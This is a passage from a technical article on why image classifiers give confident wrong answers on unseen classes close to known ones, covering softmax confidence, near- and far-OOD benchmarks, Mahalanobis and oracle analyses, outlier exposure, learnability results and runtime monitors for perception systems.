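# Confident errors of neural networks on unseen classes close to those they know, and the runtime monitors meant to catch them

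## Classifiers, confidence and classes they never learned

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its developers choose the list, collect labelled examples of each class and adjust the network until its answers match the labels. After that, the network can only answer with a class on the list, whatever picture it receives. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption. The assumption rarely holds outside the laboratory, because the world contains an unbounded number of classes that are not on the list.

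Some of those unseen classes are near-neighbour classes, which closely resemble a known class (one the network trained on). For a network that learned only cats and dogs, foxes are a near-neighbour class. Networks often give wrong but confident answers to pictures of near-neighbour classes. Since about 2016, researchers have built many detectors meant to catch these errors. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) note in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* that different research communities call the problem out-of-distribution detection, open-set recognition or anomaly detection. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not.

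### From picture to percentage

A classifier reaches its answer in stages. Most of its layers serve to turn the picture $x$ into a long list of numbers, the features. A final layer then combines the features into one raw score for each known class, and these scores are the logits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write the two steps as functions $e$ and $c$, so that the logits are $z = c(e(x))$. The softmax function converts the logits of $K$ known classes into probabilities:

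$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The largest result is the softmax confidence, which a user sees as a percentage next to the answer.

Given a picture of a fox, the cat-dog network might produce logits of 1 for cat and 5 for dog. The exponentials are about 2.7 and 148.4, and 148.4 divided by their sum is 0.98, so the output is "dog, 98%". None of the probability can go to "neither", because the sum includes only cat and dog. With two classes the formula simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-(z_{dog}-z_{cat})})$, so only the gap between the logits counts. Logits of −9 and −5 would also give 98% dog, although both scores are very low. The percentage measures only how strongly the network favours dog over cat, assuming the picture shows one of them. Under that assumption, strongly favouring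 dog may well be correct for a fox.

Training does little to help, because a network can learn to tell cats from dogs without learning any features that tell dogs from foxes. Li and colleagues make the same point with a network trained only on trucks and cars. It may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares with trucks some feature that distinguishes them from cars.

The exponential in softmax makes the problem worse because small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) observed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. In the fox example, a dog logit of 2 gives a probability of 73%, 3 gives 88% and 5 gives 98%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

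### Confident errors with other causes

A cat-dog network can also call a dog a cat. This is an ordinary mistake on a known class, because the right answer was among the network's options and more or better training might have produced it. Such mistakes can be confident too. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an average confidence of 86% on the misread digits of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, and of 80% on the errors of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that detectors should treat ordinary mistakes and inputs from unseen classes as one problem. For example, a classifier for lions and tigers should give low confidence to a misread lion, a leopard and a car alike. This makes sense for someone relying on the output, since a wrong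 label does damage whatever its cause. But they also found that popular methods for detecting OOD inputs can make ordinary mistakes harder to detect, so a good result on one task is not evidence of a good result on the other.

The 91% confidence on noise is a different kind of error, high confidence far from all training data. Most image networks use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If all the values of an input are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually stays in one region, and the gaps between the logits then grow roughly in proportion to the factor. With two classes, a gap of 0.4 gives 60% confidence and a gap ten times as large gives 98%. As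 the factor keeps growing, confidence approaches 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear coefficients in a region. They add that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper bound.

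Some methods reduce this overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probability evenly on noise images, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra class takes probability from the known classes as inputs move away from the data. But a fox photograph sits among the dog photographs, where the proof guarantees nothing.

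The last type of error occurs when a known class appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a blurred dog or a cartoon dog. This is called a covariate shift because the appearance changes while the correct label stays the same. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, so every available label is wrong. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes typical test sets for covariate shift, which are based on ImageNet, an image collection with a thousand everyday classes. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather, at five strengths each. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet classes as sketches, paintings and cartoons.

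The right response to the blurred dog is to accept it and classify it as a dog, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) insist in *OpenOOD v1.5*. A detector that reacts to anything unusual will therefore wrongly reject the blurred dog and wrongly accept a crisp, well-lit fox. When Zhang and colleagues added covariate-shifted pictures of known classes to their tests, every method they tried had serious trouble. Researchers don't all use these terms the same way, though. Valdenegro-Toro also counts the arrival of new classes as covariate shift, and treats dog breeds missing from the training set as out-of-distribution.

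### Near and far

OOD inputs that resemble the known classes are called near-OOD, and those that clearly do not are called far-OOD. For the lion-tiger classifier of Kim and colleagues, a leopard is near-OOD and a car is far-OOD. Winkens and colleagues think near-OOD inputs are more common in deployment. For example, a diagnostic system will often be used on patients with unusual combinations of diseases, but will rarely receive an image from a completely broken sensor.

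Kim and colleagues use a hierarchy of classes to decide whether an unseen class is near the known ones. The CIFAR-100 photograph set has a hundred classes in twenty groups of five, and an unseen class counts as near if it shares a group with at least one training class. They trained on 40 of the classes and used the other 60 as near-OOD. For ImageNet, they measured distances in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts as a tree. This method takes little compute and needs no network, but the hierarchy reflects what classes mean rather than how they look. CIFAR-100 puts the wolf among the large carnivores with the bear and the lion, and the fox among the medium-sized mammals with the porcupine and the skunk, so a fox counts as closer to a porcupine than to a wolf.

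Winkens and colleagues based their measure on visual confusion instead. They trained five networks on the known and the unseen classes together, with correct labels for both, and then looked at how much probability the networks still gave to the known classes when the picture showed an unseen one. If $c_k(x)$ is the average probability of known class $k$ for picture $x$, and $D$ is the set of unseen-class pictures, the confusion log probability is

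$$\mathrm{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{k\ \text{known}} c_k(x)\right)$$

An average of 20% on the known classes gives −1.6 and an average of 1% gives −4.6, so a higher value means the unseen class is nearer to the known ones. Leopards score as near to CIFAR-10, which contains cats and dogs, while oak trees and oranges score as far from it. The measure tracks what makes detection hard, but it requires labelled pictures of the unseen class. It can therefore grade a test set but is no use for a class that nobody foresaw.

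Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's thousand classes too varied to divide by meaning, so they sorted their test sets by how poorly existing detectors did on them. This is a reasonable way to rank test sets by difficulty, but it makes "near-OOD is harder" true by construction on that benchmark.

Researchers choose where to draw these boundaries, and their choices conflict. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the same benchmark, classed a set as near if it differed from the training data only in its classes, and far if the style of the pictures changed too. Under that rule Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, is near to handwritten digits because the backgrounds match, but Valdenegro-Toro lists it as far. Valdenegro-Toro lists iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, as near to ImageNet, while Zhang and colleagues list it as far.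 Even a label that researchers agree on can mislead. CIFAR-100 is a standard near-OOD set for CIFAR-10 because both show distinct objects, so apples and bottles count as near to aeroplanes and cats. A near-OOD average can therefore hide a much worse result on the few classes that do look like the training classes.

### Thresholding confidence, and counting what gets through

The oldest detector still in wide use takes the softmax confidence as its score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline. It accepts the classifier's answer if the confidence reaches a chosen threshold and rejects the input otherwise. Later work calls the score maximum softmax probability, or MSP. The method needs no retraining and no examples of unseen classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that the percentages are misleading if taken at face value. But they observed that OOD inputs tend to get lower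 confidence than correctly classified ones, and the ordering is what matters for detection. The fox shows the method's weakness, since its 98% confidence passes a threshold of 95%.

Researchers mostly report two figures for such detectors. Ranking twenty pictures of cats and dogs and five of foxes together by confidence illustrates what these figures measure.

| Fox picture | Confidence | Cat and dog pictures with higher confidence (of 20) | Result at a threshold of 0.65 |
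|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 4 | accepted |
| B | 0.90 | 14 | accepted |
| C | 0.80 | 17 | accepted |
| D | 0.60 | 19 | rejected |
| E | 0.55 | 20 | rejected |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input looks more suspicious than a random ID input. Five foxes and twenty pets make 100 pairs, and the fox has the lower confidence in 4 + 14 + 17 + 19 + 20 = 74 of them, so the AUROC is 74%. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Here that threshold is 0.65, which accepts 19 of the 20 pets and three of the five foxes, giving an FPR95 of 60%. The three accepted foxes are missed novelties, and the rejected pet is a false alarm, provided its label was right.

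A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the MSP baseline on a CIFAR-10 network with cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The baseline reached an AUROC of 95.3% but still accepted 34.7% of the OOD pictures (its FPR95). Their own method, ODIN, divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and slightly alters the picture to raise its confidence, which tends to lift ID pictures more than OOD ones. ODIN lowered the FPR95 to 4.3%. However, they had tuned its settings on a thousand pictures from each OOD set, which is not possible for an unforeseen class.

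FPR95 stands for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but papers differ on what counts as positive. Liang and colleagues call acceptance positive, which gives the meaning used above. Other authors call the alarm positive, and FPR95, read literally, is then the share of known inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. With only five foxes, the threshold must catch them all, so it has to be above 0.98. Sixteen of the twenty pets fall below it, so the same detector on the same pictures has an FPR95 of 80% instead of 60%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers using each convention and some that did not specify one. The OpenOOD benchmark switched from acceptance to alarm between its two versions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the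 two conventions by treating OOD inputs as positive but setting the threshold by 95% of the ID data. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Neither figure reflects how rare foxes are. If 10 pictures in 1,000 show a fox, the detector catches about four of them at the threshold in the table and raises about fifty false alarms, so roughly one alarm in fourteen is genuine.

The threshold is another problem, because benchmarks often reset it for each test set, while a deployed system has to use a single one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fixed one threshold for ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network so that it wrongly flagged 5% of pictures from known classes. ODIN then missed 4% of Tiny ImageNet pictures, 11% of a set of scenes called LSUN, and 51% of photographed house numbers. House numbers are a standard far-OOD set for CIFAR-10, so a detector can miss many inputs even when they are far from the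 known classes.

### Runtime monitors

A score and a threshold can act as a safety device only within a running system. A runtime monitor is a component that works beside a deployed network and accepts or rejects each of its outputs. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) presents such monitors as a complement to design-time testing, which cannot cover every input the system will meet.

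In a self-driving car, the camera feeds a recognition network, the network feeds a planner, and the planner steers. Engineers have long placed monitors at the end of this chain to check the planned action. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, points out that these monitors often assume the recognition network's output is correct. If the network has labelled an unfamiliar obstacle as a harmless known object, the plan to drive on will look sound. The survey calls for monitors that check the network's output before it reaches the planner. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats the network and its monitor as a pair, with the monitor meant to catch faults that remain after design. This monitor can be an OOD detector, or it can try to predict whether the output is wrong for any reason, an approach that engineers have tried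 on a landing aid for aircraft.

After a rejection, the simplest response is to hand the case to a person, which suits tasks that can wait a few minutes. Hein and colleagues suggest referring a doubtful diagnosis to a doctor, and using redundant sensors where a second measurement is possible. When a task cannot wait, the system may fall back on a simpler substitute. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a switch for telecommunications that passes control to a trusted system when the monitor detects a hazard. The trusted system may perform less well but protects the critical properties, and control returns once the AI system has recovered. A robot can also stop, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, cautions that a safe stop does not finish the task, and a robot holding a full mug still has to put it down.

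Timing and responsibility matter as much as the score. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that each monitored condition have a decision rule, a required response, a deadline and a named authority to resolve the event. It also lists ways monitors fail, including wrong thresholds and alert overload. Fifty false alarms for four foxes would lead to such an overload.

*Physical AI* adds that a single fault in a shared sensor or model can defeat several safeguards at once. This risk is inherent with near-neighbour classes. A monitor that thresholds softmax confidence computes its score from the same logits that led the network to classify the fox as a dog, and it will accept that answer at 98% confidence.

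## A cat classifier shown dogs: why the features overlap

Li and colleagues give an especially clear example of a detector missing a new class that is close to a known one. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It told these apart with about 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs and tried to detect from its features that these were new. The detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

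In a plot of the features, the dogs lay almost exactly on top of the cats. As in the fox example, training didn't require the network to separate the new class from its neighbour. Fur, eyes and pointed ears help to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so the network learns to respond to them. A dog also has fur, eyes and ears, so it produces much the same features as a cat. Muzzle length would separate cats from dogs, but it doesn't improve training performance once the network recognises fur. The network may still learn such a feature by accident, since training doesn't penalise extra features, but nothing makes that likely.

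Garrepalli (2022) argues in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* that choosing among three classes takes only two bits of information, so a classifier can do its job while throwing away nearly everything else in the picture.

### Mahalanobis distance

The detector in the dog experiment used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the nearest known class. It allows for the fact that some features vary more than others. The method first computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each known class $c$ from the training pictures, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies within the classes and which features vary together. With $e(x)$ for the features of picture $x$, as before, the score is

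$$s(x) = -\min_c\ (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The expression after the minimum is a squared distance. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives differences less weight in features that vary more. The minus sign turns a short distance into a high score, so the detector accepts inputs with high scores and rejects those with low scores.

Suppose a network has only two independent features, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. Cats average (6, 0) and trucks average (−6, 0).

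| Picture | Features | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking cat | (10, 0) | 16/4 + 0/1 = 4 | 256/4 + 0/1 = 64 |
| Frog | (6, 4) | 0/4 + 16/1 = 16 | 144/4 + 16/1 = 52 |
| Dog | (5, 1) | 1/4 + 1/1 = 1.25 | 121/4 + 1/1 = 31.25 |

The odd-looking cat and the frog are both a straight-line distance of four units from the average cat, but the frog differs in the feature that varies little among cats. If the features follow bell curves, 95% of cats have a squared distance below 6. A threshold of 6 correctly accepts the odd-looking cat and rejects the frog, but it also accepts the dog. Cats have an average squared distance of 2 in this example, so the dog is closer to the average cat than most cats are.

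The real network has 512 features, but the plot showed only the two directions in which they vary most, so dogs could still differ from cats in other directions. Li and colleagues do not report how softmax confidence performed on this network, or how well a detector trained on labelled dogs could have done. The experiment therefore shows that Mahalanobis distance failed, but not whether the features lacked the necessary information or the score failed to use it.

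### Unusual features, uncertain labels and new classes

Feature-based scores such as Mahalanobis distance measure whether an input's features are unusual. Output-based scores such as softmax confidence measure how strongly the network favors one known label over the others. As the experiment illustrates, neither measures whether the input belongs to a new class, and Li and colleagues conclude that using such scores for detection is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

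They show the difference between unusual and new with a single feature. Let its values follow a bell curve around 0 for known inputs and around 2 for new ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is new rises with the ratio of the two densities, which here works out as

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} = e^{2x-2}$$

At $x = 2$ the ratio is about 7, so the input is probably new if both kinds are equally common. At $x = -3$ the ratio is about 1 in 3,000, so the input is almost certainly known. A score based on distance from the known average ranks them in the opposite order, because $-3$ is further from 0 than 2. The ratio gives the right order, but computing it requires knowing what the new inputs look like.

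Uncertainty about the label goes wrong in two ways. First, a network can be sure of its answer on a new class. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small early image network, to separate cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks, and its confidence covered the same range as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. The problem also occurs in larger networks. With ImageNet as the known data, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three OOD test sets.

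A network's low confidence can also be correct for a known class. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects but carry only one official label. If a photograph shows both a keyboard and a mouse, the network should split its probability between them, which lowers its softmax confidence. Li and colleagues used human annotations that list every valid label to compare such pictures with ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. Output-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. The comparison is deliberately hard because it leaves out the many ImageNet pictures with one clear subject. But it identifies a source of false alarms that a better-trained classifier would not remove, because the uncertainty is correct.

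Their text experiment is weaker evidence about new classes. They used BART, a language model, which was 96% accurate on Multi-NLI, the collection it was trained on. Multi-NLI consists of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a similar collection based on image captions, every output-based score had an FPR95 of at least 95%. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and a network that can still label the pairs correctly should accept them. QNLI is a better test because it is a different task, pairing a question with a sentence that may contain the answer. The FPR95 on QNLI was between 83% and 88% in the detailed results, though the paper's main text puts it above 92%.

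### Testing features with an oracle

To test how well the features separate known pictures from OOD ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier they call an oracle. It learns from the features of both kinds of picture, labelled as known or OOD, and then sorts new pictures from the same two sets. Real detectors don't have such labels. They reason that if even the oracle confuses some pictures, the features do not distinguish them, so no score based on those features can. If the oracle's AUROC were 90%, they would call the remaining 10 percentage points irreducible error. They ran the test on four networks trained on ImageNet, and on the harder OOD sets the oracle could not fully separate the two groups.

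A linear test does not justify the word "irreducible". Networks often push the known classes outwards in different directions and leave unseen classes near the centre, where a linear classifier's flat boundary cannot separate them from the known classes on all sides. Mahalanobis distance gives curved boundaries, so it could, in principle, do better than the oracle. The paper describes the oracle as a proxy for the best possible score. The conclusion is certain only where known and new inputs have identical features, because any score computed from those features must then be the same for both.

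Garrepalli had already run a more flexible version of the test, using an oracle of 1,000 decision trees, which can form curved boundaries. The test also used held-out classes from the same photograph collection, which made it closer to the dog experiment. Garrepalli then retrained the network on all the classes, including the held-out ones, and applied the oracle again.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unseen classes | CIFAR-100, 80 known and 20 unseen classes |
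|---|---|---|
| Best detection score | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Oracle on the same features | 90.5% | 78.9% |
| Oracle on features trained with all classes | 98.7% | 80.9% |

On CIFAR-10, better features would have added about 8 points and a better score about 13. The network had therefore kept a good deal of information about the unseen classes, but the score missed most of it. On CIFAR-100, training on the missing classes improved the oracle by only 2 points and still left it 19 points short of perfect. Most of the difficulty there came from something other than the classes' absence from training, perhaps the tiny pictures or the network's limited ability to tell a hundred classes apart.

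Garrepalli also trained a network to both classify each CIFAR-10 picture and reconstruct it from its features, which forces the features to retain more detail. The oracle's AUROC rose to 98.3%, but the best detection score reached only 78.7%. Retaining the information is therefore not enough if the detector can't identify which features carry it.

Much of the overlap comes from the number of features. Suppose unseen pictures differ from known ones in a single feature, by three standard deviations. A distance based on that feature alone gives an AUROC of about 97%. If the distance also includes 99 features that vary independently and are unrelated to the difference, the AUROC drops to about 67%. A typical known picture then has a squared distance of about 100, give or take 14, and the shift in the useful feature adds only 9 for an unseen picture.

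Li and colleagues measured this effect by restricting Mahalanobis distance to the directions that worked best for a particular OOD set. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures, a set of surface patterns, and on the plants and animals of iNaturalist, so a developer can't choose the right directions without knowing which new class will turn up. Describing the known data more accurately doesn't help either. When they gradually replaced $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix, which turns the score into straight-line distance, the fit to the known features got worse but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

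Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in networks for scanned documents and for text. The oracle used 77 measurements of how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. For four document classes left out of training in turn, such as memos and forms, the oracle scored between 96% and 99%, while a Mahalanobis score on the same measurements reached between 82% and 91%. The gap was much wider for a class of newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, where the oracle scored 88% and every ordinary detector scored between 51% and 60%.

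### The absence of the familiar

According to the familiarity hypothesis, successful detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features, and rarely to the presence of new ones. The logit for cat is a weighted sum of the features, and most of the features with large positive weights respond to things that cats have. A picture of a bottle activates few such features for any class, so all the logits stay low and the detector rejects it. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while pictures of the other four classes strongly activated about six.

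A dog activates the cat features, so few familiar features are missing and the network tends to answer with confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". The hypothesis also predicts errors unrelated to similarity. A cat half hidden behind a sofa loses familiar features and may set off a false alarm. When researchers blurred the main object in pictures of known classes, the AUROC for distinguishing them from pictures of unseen classes fell from 67% to 54%. If a picture shows a known object next to a new one, the known object supplies all the familiar features and the detector misses the new one.

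Two groups have tried to make detectors respond to novelty itself. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) treats anything in an image that familiar features cannot explain as a sign of novelty, and reports that this reduces missed anomalies. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) attribute missed novelty to small weights in the final layer, which make a feature nearly irrelevant to the logit even if it would help separate known classes from new ones. Their score therefore uses the features both before and after multiplication by the weights, and it outperformed earlier methods on several kinds of network. Neither approach can use a feature, such as a muzzle, that the network never learned to respond to.

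### Outliers, an extra class and ensembles

An obvious repair is to show the network some unfamiliar pictures during training. Outlier exposure does this by adding a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the target. The first term trains the network to label known pictures correctly. The second trains it to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when shown an outlier $x'$, because the target $u$ gives each class the same probability. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. With three classes, the loss on an outlier is about 3.1 if the network predicts 98% cat and 1% for each of the others, and about 1.1, the minimum, if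 it predicts an even split.

Li and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network. Detection improved for most test sets with new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Accuracy on known classes in unfamiliar form, such as corrupted pictures or pictures from other collections, fell by more than 10% because the network had learned to be unsure about a wide range of pictures.

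Outliers close to the known classes have produced more encouraging results. In one experiment, researchers used a generative network to make pictures that resemble CIFAR-100 photographs but show no real object. A ResNet-50 trained with these as outliers detected CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 81.7%, up from 79.0%, and house numbers with 87.0%, up from 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 test pictures fell by less than one point. So near outliers can improve detection of classes they don't depict without greatly reducing accuracy, although this experiment did not measure accuracy on corrupted pictures.

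The reverse test is more relevant to a cat classifier shown dogs. When tested on the artificial pictures, the network without outlier exposure scored 56.4%. Training on real photographs from 500 other classes raised this only to 65.3%. Most of the pictures that closely resembled the known classes remained hard to detect.

A more direct approach is to give the network an extra output for "none of these" and train it on examples of that class. Li and colleagues tested this with two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. When they tried the remaining classes, the network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The training examples had given it no reason to distinguish porcupines from other small animals. Two classes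 of examples are very few, and a developer could add dozens of animals. But the experiment shows that an extra class covers inputs similar to its examples, not everything outside the known classes.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods use disagreement instead of examples. Several networks trained on the same data may give different answers to a strange input even if each is confident. The total uncertainty of their averaged answer then splits into two parts:

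$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and $\theta$ stands for one network's parameters. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second measures their disagreement, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. If half the networks give "cat, 98%" and half give "truck, 98%", the total is 1 bit and disagreement accounts for 0.86 of it. If they all give "cat, 98%", disagreement is zero. A dog is likely to produce this kind of agreement, because every network learned from the same images of cats, aeroplanes and trucks.

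Li and colleagues add that disagreement should shrink as the training set grows, because the data leave less doubt about the right parameters. With unlimited data it would vanish, although new classes would still exist. They trained a linear layer on fixed features to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and applied a Bayesian approximation to it. As they added data, its ability to detect new classes did decline towards that of a single network. The argument is less convincing for whole networks, because networks trained on unlimited pictures of cats, aeroplanes and trucks can agree on all such pictures and still disagree about dogs.

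The benefit of ensembles varies in practice. Combining five ResNet-50s raised the AUROC on artificial near-OOD pictures from 78.9% to 84.7% for CIFAR-10, but only from 56.6% to 57.2% for CIFAR-100. These pictures were selected partly because other networks disagreed about them, which should have favoured the ensembles.

Reducing confidence far from the training data helps with the dog no more than with the fox. Hein and colleagues also tried a stronger version of their noise training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that this version searches near each noise image for the point where confidence is highest and lowers it there. Confidence on ordinary test pictures stayed high, as intended. A cat that got 98% before this training should therefore still get about 98% afterwards, and so will a dog with the same features.

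### How far the argument holds

Li and colleagues' experiments show specific failures: overlapping confidence in the car-truck network, false alarms on pictures with several valid labels, and scores well below the oracle's. The claim that classifiers trained only on known classes are unfit for detection is conceptual, because it is based on the fact that nothing in their training requires them to represent what makes a new class new. Detection therefore isn't guaranteed to work, but this argument doesn't establish how often it will fail.

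Defenders of OOD detection can reply that an indirect measure may still be useful, just as doctors use a thermometer to check for infection because infections often cause fever. For document classes held out from training in Balachandran, plain Mahalanobis distance on the network's features reached between 86% and 94%. This is a good reply for new classes in general, but it is much weaker for near-neighbour classes, which are the cases that matter, because they lack the indirect sign, like infections without fever.

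The 53.7% for dogs may reflect the choice of detector, Mahalanobis distance, as well as the features. Mahalanobis distance often does badly on held-out classes from the same dataset. On one set of CIFAR-10 splits, with six known and four unseen classes, it averaged an AUROC of 59.7%, while the largest logit averaged 88.3% on the same networks. The car-truck experiment suggests that detectors using a network's outputs can fail just as badly, but it used a different and much smaller network.

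Detection performance also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. As classification accuracy increased, average detection performance rose and then fell, and the effect of training varied by detector. Near-total overlap occurred in a single ResNet-18, but we can't tell from that example how common it is.

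A faulty test can also explain near-chance results. Balachandran traced an AUROC of 32.6% to a benchmark that labelled memos as OOD even though the network had trained on them. After the network was retrained without memos, the same detector scored 91.1%. The dog experiment doesn't have this flaw, since its network was trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

### What learning theory allows

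Without assumptions about the new classes, no method that learns only from known examples can guarantee detecting them better than chance, because a new class could consist of inputs just like those the detector rates as most familiar. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their own 2022 work on which assumptions would be enough. They score a detector $h$ by its error on known inputs, $R^{in}(h)$, and on OOD inputs, $R^{out}(h)$. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, the overall error is $(1-\alpha)R^{in}(h) + \alpha R^{out}(h)$. Detection counts as learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as its training set grows, for every problem in a given family. Since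 the method never sees OOD inputs, it can't know $\alpha$ and must do well whatever its value. This is possible only if

$$\inf_h\big[(1-\alpha)R^{in}(h)+\alpha R^{out}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{in}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{out}(h)$$

where $\inf_h$ means the lowest value that any available detector can achieve. In words, the best detector overall must also be the best on each kind of input taken separately.

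This condition fails when the features of cats and dogs overlap. The right-hand side is zero, because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on known inputs and one that rejects everything makes none on OOD inputs. Now suppose that 30% of cats and 30% of dogs are spread identically over the same region of the features, and that half the inputs are dogs. Every detector then gets at least 15% of all inputs wrong, because accepting an input in that region is a mistake if it is a dog, and rejecting it is a mistake if it is a cat. The left-hand side is therefore at least 0.15, so detection is not learnable.

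Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when the two kinds of input don't overlap. This happens if the method chooses from a limited range of detectors, as neural networks of a fixed size do, and the number of possible inputs is infinite. A finite set of cat pictures, for example, is not enough to determine exactly where cats end and dogs begin. They also found cases where detection can be learned, including far-OOD detection, in which the new images clearly differ from the known ones in both class and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

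Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are less pessimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that different problems in a family may need different amounts of data, with no common limit. Even then, OOD detection is not always learnable when known and OOD inputs merely don't overlap, but it is learnable when every OOD input lies more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from all possible known inputs. A detector can then accept whatever falls within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a new class, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as the examples fill in the known region. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data often have helpful properties of this kind.

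Whether such a gap exists between cats and dogs depends on where the detector measures distance. People can tell clear photographs of cats and dogs apart, so the images themselves must differ. But the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gives many of these photographs nearly the same features, so a detector that uses those features has little or no gap to work with.

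## Digits, clothing and traffic signs: monitors that check hidden-layer values

Program analysis, the study of what software can and cannot do, often uses abstraction, which replaces a large set of values with a simple shape that contains them all, such as an interval. Around 2018, researchers began to apply this idea to neural networks. Their monitors record the values that a hidden layer produces for training pictures, enclose them in a simple shape, and reject any later input whose values fall outside it. The overlap between cats and dogs suggests that these monitors can miss a new class, because a shape that encloses a known class also encloses any new class whose values lie among the known ones.

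### Training on some classes and testing on all

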